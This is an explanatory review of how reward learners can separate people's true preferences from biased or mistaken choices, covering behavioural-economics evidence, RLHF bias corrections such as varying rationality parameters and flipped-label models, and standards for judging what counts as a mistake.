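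If pharmacists and other shoppers want the same things from a pill and choose with the same amount of noise, the gap between them measures the other shoppers' misperception. The gap is about 1.3 in log-odds, though this conversion is rough because both figures pool people with different tastes. There was a similar but smaller effect for pantry staples such as salt and sugar, where chefs devoted 12 percentage points less of their purchases to national brands than similar people in other jobs. Across a wider range of products, misinformation seemed to explain a sizeable share of the extra money people pay for branded health products, but much less for most food and drink.

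Experts may differ from other customers in more than their knowledge, which weakens the comparison. A pharmacist might care less about packaging, or feel less reassured by a familiar name. If a trusted brand makes a worried customer feel better, part of the gap belongs in V. Comparing people with similar incomes and education reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people don't become pharmacists at random.

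In an online experiment reported in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (Allcott and Taubinsky, 2015), participants chose between incandescent bulbs and compact fluorescent bulbs, which cost more to buy but use less electricity. A randomly selected group then learned about running costs and bulb lifetimes, and everyone chose again. The information raised the average amount that people would pay for the efficient bulbs by about $2.30 and, at market prices, increased the share who chose them by about 12 percentage points.

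Many participants still preferred incandescent bulbs after seeing the figures, so a learner that treated every purchase of one as a mistake would overcorrect. Allcott and Taubinsky concluded that, within their model, imperfect information and inattention might justify a moderate subsidy for efficient bulbs but could not by themselves justify a ban on incandescent ones.

Random assignment ensures that the two groups have the same tastes on average, but the learner still relies on the assumption that the information removed the misperception without creating a new one. People who have just read about electricity costs might give them too much weight, or might choose what they think the experimenter wants. The researchers also ran an experiment in shops, where information had no statistically detectable effect on which bulbs people bought, so the size of the online effect may not carry over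 to ordinary shopping.

### People whose choices change with the frame

In the sales tax case, it is fairly clear which price tag informs people better, but often no way of presenting a choice is clearly better. For example, employees are more likely to join a pension plan if the employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out than if they have to sign up. Economists call each way of presenting the choice a frame. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, ask what choices reveal when the analyst doesn't know which frame is right.

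Suppose 80% of employees join a plan when enrolment is automatic and 50% join when they have to sign up. An analyst can divide the employees into three groups by assuming that the frame doesn't change how much anyone values the plan and that automatic enrolment doesn't make anyone less likely to join. The 50% who sign up would then also stay in under automatic enrolment, and the 20% who opt out wouldn't sign up if they had to. The other 30% join only when enrolment is automatic.

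If the people who choose the same way under both frames are choosing what they prefer, the share of them who prefer the plan is

$$\frac{Y_0}{Y_0 + (1 - Y_1)} = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.2} = 71\%$$

where Y₀ is the share who join when they have to sign up and Y₁ the share who join when enrolment is automatic. For the 30% who follow the frame, the choices say nothing. All of them may prefer the plan, or none of them, so the share of all employees who prefer it lies somewhere between 50% and 80%.

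To get a single figure for everyone, an analyst needs to know how people's preferences relate to their susceptibility to the frame. If the two are unrelated, the 71% applies to all employees. But people who follow the default may be younger and poorer than the rest, for example, and so have less use for the plan. Goldin and Reck develop ways to study this relationship using people's recorded characteristics, and illustrate them with data on automatic enrolment.

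Random noise can invalidate the division into groups. If every employee joins with probability 80% under one frame and 50% under the other, independently each time, the totals will be the same as in the first case, but no group of employees always joins. As with pooled votes, only repeated choices could distinguish the two cases.

Consistency across frames also doesn't prove that a choice is right. The chooser in the running example may overvalue B whichever answer comes first and whatever colour the buttons are. Varying a frame only exposes misperceptions that depend on that frame, so someone who makes the same mistake under both frames is treated as having revealed a preference.

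### Trusted labels

A learner can test whether a proposed correction helps by using a few comparisons whose right answers are known. LLMBar contains 419 pairs of answers labelled by people, including deliberately misleading pairs in which the worse answer looks better. In one misleading group, the longer answer was right 13% of the time, but GPT-4o-mini chose it 40% of the time. Xu and colleagues used the human labels to fit a correction for length and formatting, then tested it on pairs not used in the fitting. Agreement with the human labels rose from 58% to 86%. In the group of ordinary pairs, where the model did not favour longer answers excessively, agreement barely changed, from 94% to 93%.

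That approach needs labels for much of the data. Another needs only a small number of trusted labels. It corrects the scores by assuming that quality is unrelated to length, then uses the labels to decide whether to keep the correction. Xu and colleagues keep it only if the corrected scores agree with the trusted labels at least as often as the uncorrected ones. They tried this with five judges and 60 pools of answers, and drew 100 random sets of labels for each pool.

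With five trusted labels, the test accepted a harmful correction twice in 6,000 decisions. With ten or more it never did, although 60 pools are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 6% per pool. The test was much worse at recognising useful corrections, accepting 22% of them with five labels and 59% with 40, but only 51% with 60. In the pools where correction was appropriate, the method found 76% of the best answers with 40 labels, compared with 85% when the correction was always applied.

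Whether a correction helps depends mainly on how closely the feature tracks true quality. If each unit of length raises scores by c through bias and by m through real improvements in quality, uncorrected scores are wrong by c per unit and fully corrected ones by m. The correction therefore does more harm than good roughly when m is larger than c. In terms of ρ, the correlation between quality and length, this happens when

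$$\rho > c\,\frac{\text{sd}(\ell)}{\text{sd}(V)}$$

where sd is the standard deviation across answers. With a bias of 1, standard deviations of 0.5 for the feature and 1 for quality would put the limit at 0.5. In simulations with a bias of 1, Xu and colleagues found that the correction began to do harm at a correlation of about 0.45. Across different set-ups, the crossing point ranged from 0.22 to 0.60. A developer can't compare a dataset with this limit without some measure of true quality, which again requires trusted labels.

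Correcting for a bias that doesn't exist can also make results worse. For a simulated judge without bias, the model with a correction term found 79% of the best answers, compared with 86% for the ordinary model.

The approach depends on labels that measure V, but a trusted source may share the bias being tested. Nectar is a dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. Correcting for length on Nectar lowered the share of the best answers found from 58% to 52%. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a case where length legitimately tracks the right ranking, but they also note that GPT-4 rewards detail. If GPT-4 overrates detail, its rankings would make a useful correction look harmful.

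### Asking people what they believe

Some misperceptions come from false beliefs about what an option will lead to, and a learner can query people about those beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies raters' beliefs about the agent they are helping to train. Standard methods assume that raters judge a piece of behaviour by its rewards, or by what a perfect agent could achieve from that point on. The researchers propose that raters also consider what they think this particular agent can do.

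For example, suppose a rater compares two routes for a robot. The short route is worth 10 if the robot stays on it and −20 if it falls off, and the long route is always worth 5. The robot stays on the short route 95% of the time, but the rater believes it does so only 70% of the time.

| Chance of staying on the short route | Expected value of the short route | Value of the long route | Better route |
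|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (true) | 8.5 | 5 | Short |
| 70% (rater's belief) | 1 | 5 | Long |

The rater undervalues the short route by 7.5 and chooses the long one. A learner given only this choice might infer that the rater dislikes short routes or considers a fall much worse than −20. If the learner is also given the rater's belief that the short route succeeds 70% of the time, it can explain the choice with the original values. The rater would choose the short route if they believed its success rate was above 83%.

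Dandekar and colleagues found in a study with human participants that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and that simple interventions could change those beliefs. They also prove a limit on how much worse the trained agent can become as raters' beliefs move away from an ideal set. In simulations, it was often a mistake for raters to assume that the agent would act perfectly. Developers may therefore get better data by showing raters what the agent can do before asking for comparisons.

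Asking Alice whether she expected to win would help to show whether she called in the poker game to win money or to flatter Bob. This works only if people report the beliefs they act on, and Alice may have good reasons not to. People with correct beliefs can also still make other errors, such as giving too much weight to a polished style.

### What each kind of evidence requires

The methods differ in how much of the sum V + b they can separate into its two terms, and each still relies on an assumption that needs justification.

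| Evidence | What it identifies | What the learner must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Response times | Often, which option has the higher V + b, without knowing the shape of the noise | Larger perceived differences lead to faster choices |
| The same content in two presentations | How much the presentation affects choices | The presentation does not change V, and the learner knows which response to treat as unbiased |
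| Better-informed choosers | The part of b that information removes | Both groups have the same V, and the information creates no new bias |
| Choices under two frames | The preferences of people who choose consistently, and a range for everyone | The frame pushes nobody the wrong way, and consistent choices are correct |
| Trusted labels | Whether a correction brings the scores closer to the labels | The labels measure V and do not share the bias |
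| Stated beliefs | The part of b that comes from false expectations | People report the beliefs they act on, and the learner knows the facts |

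## How can a learner model the bias explicitly?

Evidence about a bias is of little use to a learner whose model doesn't include it, because the learner will still attribute the bias to the scores or to noise. Researchers have tried four ways of including the bias in the model. Each requires some assumption about the bias, because a learner can't determine what it is like from the choices alone.

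| Strategy | Assumption about the error | What the learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| Name the biases in advance | It takes one of a few known forms | A formula for each form |
| Learn the planner from data | It follows the same rule in similar tasks | Some known rewards, or people who are close to optimal |
| Predict whole policies | The same person keeps making it | The reward function |
| Vary β | It is likelier in some comparisons than in others | A judgement of which comparisons those are |

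### Naming the biases in advance

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who may hold false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its immediate value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of one day, a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When day 30 arrives, they switch to preferring the $100. A "naive" person doesn't foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and plans around it.

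In one scenario, Alice walks across a small grid that has a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut store. She takes the shortest route towards the café but goes into the donut store she passes on the way. This makes little sense if she wanted a donut all along, because the other branch was closer to where she started.

To illustrate how a naive planner could end up there, suppose k is 1. Suppose also that a donut is worth 10 on arrival and −7 one step later, and a meal at the café is worth 5 on arrival and 6 one step later.

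| Where Alice is | Discounted value of the nearest donut store | Discounted value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 3 steps from a store and 6 from the café | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| Passing the second store, 1 step from it and 3 from the café | 2.67 | 2.45 |

Alice sets out for the café but gives in to temptation on the way and eats a donut at the second store. A learner can infer that the café is worth between about 2.5 and 5.9 to her on arrival. If it were worth less, she would have gone straight to the first store, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second. Anywhere in that range, the café is worth more to her in total than the donut she ate.

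The learner would not normally know the other numbers either, so Evans and colleagues treat the utilities, the beliefs, k, the amount of noise and the type of planner as unknown, and use Bayes' rule to find which combinations make the observed walk likely. For Alice's walk, they infer that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she slightly prefers the café.

False beliefs can also explain a choice. Beth, a sophisticated walker, takes a longer route to the café to avoid the second donut store. But if a noodle shop on that route is closed, she may instead have gone that way for noodles, wrongly believing the shop was open. The model allows for both explanations.

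In the last scenario, the same person ends up at the donut store twice and at the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, and 54% of the 50 people who judged the same three episodes chose the café. This agreement is weaker than it looks because the judges may have been evenly split. The paper reports a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but a 95% margin for 50 yes-or-no answers would be about 14. The share of people who choose an answer also measures something different from a model's confidence in it.

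The other comparisons with human judges are more convincing. In one, 120 people saw earlier episodes in which the walker went to the café, then rated several explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk. They rated temptation highest. In another, 71 different people wrote their own explanations without seeing those episodes. For each walk, the three most common types of explanation were also the three ranked highest by the model.

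People and the model may still share mistaken assumptions about others, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority. A more practical limitation is that someone has to think of each bias and write a formula for it. The model will attribute the effects of any missing bias to preferences, beliefs or noise.

When the list of biases is right, a bias can help the learner, as with the short-sighted drivers that Chan and colleagues simulated. In another example from their paper, an optimistic person risks falling into a hole to reach the larger reward, while a rational person stays away whatever the rewards are. The learner can therefore infer more about the rewards from the optimistic person's behavior.

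### Separating goals from expectations

A learner can also allow for false beliefs without specifying what they are. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider raters who compare short clips of a robot's behaviour. A rater may prefer a clip because of what happens in it or because of what they expect to happen next. The paper's model scores a clip that ends in state $s_T$ as

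$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + W(s_T)$$

where r is the reward for each action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and W is the future reward that the rater expects from the final state, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose the rater wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and each step has a reward of -1. Clip A shows one step to the left edge of a grid, and clip B shows two steps towards the treasure on the right. A rater who wrongly believes that the robot can leave through the left edge and reappear on the right will prefer A. If a learner has a correct model of the grid and assumes that the rater shares it, it will infer that the rater values the left edge for its own sake. Marklund and Van Roy's model can instead assign the left edge a high W and leave its reward unchanged.

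The learner can use the data to separate r from W because r counts at every step and W counts only at the end. When two clips end in the same state, W cancels, and the choice depends only on the rewards along the way.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated raters who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them believed that the robot could pass through walls. The learner recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. (The researchers had made the task harder by leaving out clips with the same final state. Using only such clips made learning faster.)

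This approach corrects raters' errors about what comes after a clip. If a rater overrates something in the clip itself, the error goes into r, just as a misperception goes into a Bradley-Terry score.

### Learning the planner from data

A learner could try to learn how people plan instead of naming their biases. *On the Feasibility of Learning Human Biases for Reward Inference*, a set of slides by Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, presents the motivation as a conversation between researchers. One suggests treating people as noisily rational. Another, representing a 2015 argument by Paul Christiano, objects that this limits a system to human performance, because the system doesn't know how the human made a mistake.

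*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) trains a neural network to act as the planner. Any reward function can fit any behaviour given a suitable planner, so the researchers had to restrict the possibilities. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and then tried two further assumptions.

- The learner knows the reward function in some of the tasks. It trains the network to predict behaviour in those tasks, then holds the network fixed and looks for rewards that explain behaviour in the others.
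- The learner knows no rewards, but people are close to optimal. The network starts by imitating an optimal planner, and the learner then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. This start favours the true reward over its opposite, because a person who pursued the opposite reward would be very far from optimal.

Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias, but the researchers lost much more accuracy by replacing an exact planning algorithm with a network. They needed the network because training requires a differentiable planner, one whose predictions change smoothly as its parameters change. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, learners would need to combine flexible methods with knowledge of specific human biases.

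That conclusion partly reflects the networks available in 2019. Better networks could reduce the loss from approximate planning, but the learner would still need known rewards or some assumption about how well people plan.

### Errors that repeat and errors that fade

Shah and colleagues wanted to learn how people plan in general. A learner can also try to find out which mistakes a particular person tends to repeat. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) does this by randomly drawing a whole policy, instead of making a new random draw for every action as a standard Boltzmann-rational model does. Drawing a whole policy links the person's actions over time.

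Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between A and B, and A is better by 1, so the standard formula gives A a 73% chance each time. Under that formula, the probability of picking B ten times in a row is about two in a million, but even after that happens, the model still predicts A with 73% probability. If instead 73% of people always pick A and 27% always pick B, a person's first choice is enough to predict all their later ones.

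The Boltzmann policy distribution applies this idea to more complicated behaviour. It starts with a prior over policies and updates it as the person acts within a single episode. Laidlaw and Dragan report that it predicted human behaviour and helped an AI system collaborate with people as well as models that imitate human data did, but with far less data.

This method is useful for a robot that has to work alongside someone. It is less useful for a learner that has to infer what the person values, because it starts from a reward function and learns how the person departs from it. For example, always choosing B counts as an error only because the reward function already ranks A higher.

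These models assume that people's errors persist. More recently, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) deals with people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries various film genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. An observer sees which films they choose but not how much they enjoy them.

The paper first assumes only that the person has "no regret", which means that the average reward they lose by not always taking the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do almost as well as the person by copying their latest choice. But the observer can't learn how much the person likes anything else. Someone who always watches thrillers would have no regret whether they like every genre equally or hate all the others.

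To learn the strength of preferences, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β and that the person's estimates of the rewards converge on the true ones. The observer can then infer the rewards from how often the person has chosen each option. For example, suppose a person overvalues B by 1.5 at first, and this error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of choices. The average overvaluation is about 0.3 over the first 100 choices and 0.03 over the first 10,000. More data therefore reduces the effect of this bias, which it would not do for a constant bias. The guarantee depends on people learning from their mistakes, so it does not apply to a diner who has ordered the large portion and regretted it every week for years.

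### Lowering β for suspect comparisons

The remaining strategy keeps the Boltzmann formula but lets its rationality parameter, β, vary. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) fitted a separate β to each type of feedback, such as demonstrations and comparisons. This improved reward learning even when people had systematic biases. Overestimating people's rationality could do serious harm. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, let β depend on the person's situation.

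*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets β depend on which answer the annotator chose. One example is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's Linda problem. After reading that Linda is outspoken and concerned with social justice, most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An annotator who makes this mistake should get a low β, but one who answers the same question correctly should not.

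A language model estimates the probability D that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-k(\theta - D))}$$

where θ is the threshold at which β equals 0.5 and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In the larger of two experiments, Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.4. A choice with D = 0.3 then has a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 has a β of 0.05, so the formula works almost like a filter.

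The researchers used two existing datasets of questions designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions about eight biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. CogBias has about 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases, but the researchers left out stereotyping. They reduced each question to a correct answer and an answer typical of the bias. Instead of using human annotators, they simulated biased ones by giving each question four labels, three marking the biased answer as preferred and one marking the correct answer.

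They trained reward models on these labels, then used the reward models to train Mistral-7B, a small open language model.

| Version of the language model | Correct answers, CogBias | Correct answers, BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 42% | 41% |
| Trained with β = 1 for every label | 2% | 10% |
| Trained with a lower β for suspected bias | 68% | 49% |

Neither other fixed values of β nor random ones did better than β = 1. On BRU, the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant because the test set had only 21 questions. On CogBias, the method still reached 54% with five biased labels for each correct one, and it also improved a second model, Qwen3-8B, from 46% to 60%.

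### Why the ratio of the two β values matters

A short calculation shows what lowering β can achieve. Take one question, and let d be the score of the correct answer minus the score of the biased one. Write β_c for the β of the label that prefers the correct answer and β_b for the β of the three labels that prefer the biased one. The total loss is

$$L(d) = \ln(1 + e^{-\beta_c d}) + 3\ln(1 + e^{\beta_b d})$$

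and its slope at d = 0 is

$$L'(0) = \frac{3\beta_b - \beta_c}{2}$$

The loss curves upwards everywhere, so it has a single lowest point. d is positive there only if the slope at zero is negative, and a positive d means the correct answer is ahead. The fitted order is therefore right exactly when β_c is more than three times β_b. With n biased labels for each correct one, β_c would have to be more than n times β_b.

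| β of the correct label | β of the biased labels | Fitted difference d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.45 |

If every label has the same β, the fitted difference is −ln 3/β. This is negative for every positive β, so no single value can reverse the order. Lowering β for all labels widens the gap, which reaches −11 at β = 0.1. Choosing β at random for each label doesn't help either, because the average β is the same for correct and biased labels.

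The calculation also explains why β has to depend on the annotator's answer. If it depends only on the question, all four labels on that question share the same β, and the majority wins. When Horter and colleagues tried a version on BRU that used only the question, it gave 9% correct answers, no better than a fixed β. (A reward model shares its parameters across questions, so the threshold of three is a guide to its behaviour and not an exact rule.)

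The language model that detects bias therefore provides information that the labels lack. It identified the more biased answer in 98% of pairs in BRU and 82% in CogBias. For each of the 21 types of bias in CogBias that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model's accuracy was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four types it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one point. Poor detection did not make results worse, which Horter and colleagues find reassuring, but the model trained with a fixed β was right less than 2% of the time, so the results could hardly have been worse.

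The detector for CogBias also depends on a modest amount of trusted data. For each type of bias, the researchers used 20 labelled examples to check whether the detector's scores pointed the wrong way, and reversed them if so. They also chose k and θ by how well the reward model picked the correct answers in a validation set.

Ranking the options correctly is also easier than recovering their true utilities. In the running example, the chooser picks B 62% of the time although A is better by 1. Suppose a detector flags every choice of B, and choices of A keep a β of 1. With any β below about 0.61 for the flagged choices, the learner ranks A above B. A β of 0.29 gives the true difference of 1, but a β of 0.05 gives a difference of 3.1, and the learner can't tell from the choices which β is right.

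Lowering β works by giving suspect comparisons less influence. It doesn't describe the bias, because a positive β never makes the worse answer the more likely choice.

### Models of unreliable raters and flipped labels

Methods that estimate the reliability of raters also give some labels less influence, but they don't use an outside judge. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each rater a quality q between 0 and 1. With probability q the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, and otherwise they guess as if flipping a fair coin:

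$$P(\text{rater picks A over B}) = q\,F(s_A - s_B) + \frac{1-q}{2}$$

F is again the logistic function. The method estimates the scores and the raters' qualities together by checking how well each rater's choices match the current scores.

This works well when unreliable raters really are careless. Aczel and colleagues resampled the raters in a study of image compression and checked how often each method still ranked the leading system first. With raters who had not passed a visual screening, their method did so 61% of the time, compared with 24% for a Bradley-Terry model that treated all raters alike. Among screened raters, the two methods were almost equally accurate, at 99.9% and 98.9%. (Two of the researchers worked for the company that funded this dataset and sells such evaluations.)

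If most raters share a bias, however, the method may give too much weight to the wrong raters. Suppose a rater has a quality of 0.8. When the rater makes a choice to which the current scores give a 90% probability, the method calculates an 88% probability that the choice was informed. When the rater makes the opposite choice, that figure drops to 44%. If the scores already contain the majority's bias, a careful rater who resists it looks like someone who often guesses. The method would then lower that rater's influence and strengthen the bias.

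Some raters in the unscreened group agreed with the final ranking less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The model can reduce such a rater's quality to zero, but it can't treat their choices as evidence for the opposite ranking.

A learner can model the bias as flipped labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) assumes that annotators first choose according to a Bradley-Terry model and that the label is then reversed with probability ε. This probability varies between comparisons, and the method predicts it from the lengths of the answers, how improbable their wording is under the language model, and how clearly the model separates them. As with random flips, the recorded share of choices for A is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where p is the original probability of choosing A. When the estimated ε is above 50%, training pushes the model towards the answer labelled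 as rejected.

The researchers tested this by reversing up to 40% of the labels in two preference datasets, according to features of the answers. On one of them, UltraFeedback, a small language model trained with their method picked the right answer in 71% of test comparisons, compared with 54% for the best of five other methods. But the researchers used a logistic formula to choose which labels to flip, and their method also uses a logistic formula, with fewer features, to find them. Real annotators' errors may not follow such a formula.

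The method also treats the first stage as the annotator's true intention. Xu, Ye and colleagues say that noise usually comes from outside factors, such as distractions, rather than errors in the decision itself. A misperception that affects the decision therefore counts as part of the intention, unless the flipping model happens to capture it.

Nor can the recorded choices alone determine how many labels were flipped. The running example's 38% fits all of these explanations:

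| Original probability of choosing A | Share of labels flipped | Which answer is better? |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 76% | A, by 1 |
| 38% | 0% | B, by 0.5 |
| 27% | 24% | B, by 1 |

The first and last rows are mirror images because replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε leaves the formula unchanged, much as reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged. Predicting ε from features of the answers doesn't remove this symmetry, because a logistic formula can represent 1 − ε as easily as ε. The researchers train the language model on the labels as recorded before estimating which ones were flipped. This order favours the explanation in which most labels are right, so the method is likely to keep a bias that most annotators share.

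## By what standard is a perceived preference mistaken?

Calling b an error assumes there is a V that the person's choice fails to express. Every correction described so far took V from a source such as a trusted label, a pharmacist's purchases or a price tag that includes the tax. Economists and psychologists have proposed four general standards for V, and the same choice can be mistaken by one standard but not by another. Critics doubt that a settled V exists in many of the cases people want to correct.

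### Four standards for true utility

The most familiar standard is what a person would choose with full information and careful reflection. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein count a decision as bad if people would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden use the philosopher Daniel Hausman's term "preference purification" for attempts to reconstruct such choices.

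Another standard is how an option feels. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain it brings. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He never remembers the shock, so he is indifferent between them every morning. The toasters have the same decision utility but very different experienced utilities.

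People with normal memories make related errors. They tend to judge an episode by the average of its most intense moment and its last, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Suppose a medical procedure causes pain of 4, 6 and 8 in successive minutes, and a doctor could add a fourth minute with pain of 3. Total pain would rise from 18 to 21, but the average of the worst and last moments would fall from 8 to 5.5. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, leaving the instrument in place for about an extra minute improved patients' ratings of the procedure afterwards. By the standard of total experience, a patient who would rather repeat the longer version is mistaken, even if the preference is sincere. Kahneman and colleagues apply this standard only where a separate value judgement has already established that experience is what matters.

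Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define welfare in terms of choice. They separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, such as the time of the choice or how a screen presents it. Roughly, x counts as better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions. When choices conflict, the analyst either accepts that there is no ranking or excludes some conditions as unreliable, for example because they impair attention. The analyst can't tell from the choices which conditions to exclude. If someone plans to eat fruit but later takes cake, one analyst may trust the plan because it was free of temptation, and another may trust the later choice because the person didn't appreciate the cake until then.

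Taken literally, this criterion gives no ranking of A and B in the running example, because a noisy chooser sometimes takes A and sometimes B. An analyst could rank the options by how often each is chosen, but that would put B above A.

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin (2008) start from an explicit theory of the mistake. As Infante and colleagues describe the method, the analyst infers people's beliefs from the bets they accept, assuming that people want more money and better odds. If those beliefs are false, the analyst works out what they would have chosen with correct ones.

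### A rater who prefers the longer answer

Suppose a rater compares two equally accurate answers, one of which has 300 extra words, and takes the longer one 82% of the time. The fitted score difference is 1.5. Whether that belongs in b or in V depends on the standard:

| Standard | It is a bias if | It is a taste if |
|---|---|---|
| Full information and reflection | The rater would lose the preference on learning that both answers contain the same facts | The rater would still want the longer answer |
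| Experienced utility | Reading the longer answer is no more pleasant overall | Reading it is more pleasant overall |
| Choices in reliable conditions | The preference appears only in conditions the analyst excludes, such as a ten-second limit | The preference appears in all the remaining conditions |
| Explicit theory of the mistake | The rater's bets reveal a belief that the longer answer contains more facts | The rater's bets show that they know it doesn't |

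The third row treats length as part of the option. Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating features of the option from ancillary conditions by imagining that someone else makes the decision. A red car stays red whoever chooses it, and a long answer stays long. A ten-second limit applies to the person choosing, so it is an ancillary condition.

To apply the fourth standard, an experimenter could let the rater choose between two bets, one that pays $10 if the longer answer contains more facts and one that pays $10 if a coin lands heads. A rater who picks the first bet thinks the longer answer has a more than 50% chance of containing more facts. Further bets can also help divide the 1.5. If they show that the rater expects two extra facts, each worth 0.5 to them, the false belief explains 1.0 and the other 0.5 stays in V.

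The standards can easily conflict. A rater might know that the extra words add nothing and find them tedious, but still choose the longer answer every time because its thoroughness is reassuring. Under experienced utility, this is a bias if the tedium outweighs the reassurance, while under the other three standards it is a taste. A rater who wrongly expects the longer answer to contain more facts, and does so under all conditions, is biased under the first and fourth standards but not under the third, unless the analyst excludes misinformed choices.

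Experience is hard to measure, though it may look like the most objective of the four. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) note that people mispredict how they will feel, partly because they underestimate how much they will adapt to new circumstances. Reports of present happiness are also unreliable, because the weight people give to each part of their lives depends on what they are thinking about at the time.

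### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes people have an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, whose choices are distorted by psychological errors. They see no psychological evidence for such an agent.

One of their examples is a 1990 experiment in which some students received a coffee mug and stated the price at which they would sell it, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. Everyone could leave with either the mug or the money, yet the sellers' median valuation was $7.12 and the choosers' was $3.12. Being told that you already own a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much. But an inconsistency like this shows at most that there is an error somewhere, not which figure is wrong. If the mug's true value V is $3.12, the sellers overvalue it by $4, and if V is $7.12, the choosers undervalue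 it by $4.

Thaler and Sunstein would judge a preference by what a perfect reasoner would choose. Infante and colleagues test this standard with Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently, and "SuperReasoner", who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still find that nothing determines how much enjoyment the extra health is worth. If so, he can follow his inclination towards the more prominent dish without making an error in reasoning. His choices would then depend on the display as consistently as Joe's do, and a learner would record this as a bias even though he had made no mistake.

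The same difficulty affects corrections based on a theory of rational choice. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, people first choose between these two gambles:

- Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2 pays $2.5 million with probability 10%, $500,000 with probability 89%, and otherwise nothing.

They then choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 (gamble 3) and a 10% chance of $2.5 million (gamble 4). Many people take gambles 1 and 4. With u for the utility of each prize and EU for the expected utility of each gamble,

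$$EU_1 - EU_2 = 0.11\,u(500{,}000) - 0.10\,u(2.5\text{m}) - 0.01\,u(0) = EU_3 - EU_4$$

so anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers gamble 1 must also prefer gamble 3. The statistician Leonard Savage first chose 1 and 4 himself, then reconsidered and decided that he had been wrong about 4. He could presumably have given up gamble 1 instead, since the theory doesn't say which choice to change.

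Some economists would correct such choices automatically. They estimate how much weight a person gives to each probability, then replace those weights with the true probabilities. Infante and colleagues object that people in this experiment know the probabilities, because the experimenter has just stated them, so they don't hold the false beliefs that the correction assumes.

### Preferences that people construct when asked

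Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's work on the construction of preference suggests that a person may have no settled V until someone asks the question. In 1971 they reported that many people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, but put a higher price on the unlikely one. People seem to pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the money when pricing. If they work out a preference on the spot, each procedure may help create the preference it appears to measure.

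Circumstances can also affect what people choose. In a 1998 field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. A learner could treat the after-lunch choice as the true preference, but a hungry person could equally be the best judge of what a hungry person will want.

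*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) concludes that preferences are not basic, because people derive them from their values and reasons. It suggests modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by separate standards, such as accuracy and clarity, then weighs those standards against one another, then decides. The weights can change with the context, so a rater who wants a long explanation of a medical diagnosis may want one line about a shop's opening hours. A model that fits a single bonus for length to both cases would be wrong in both, although the rater made no error.

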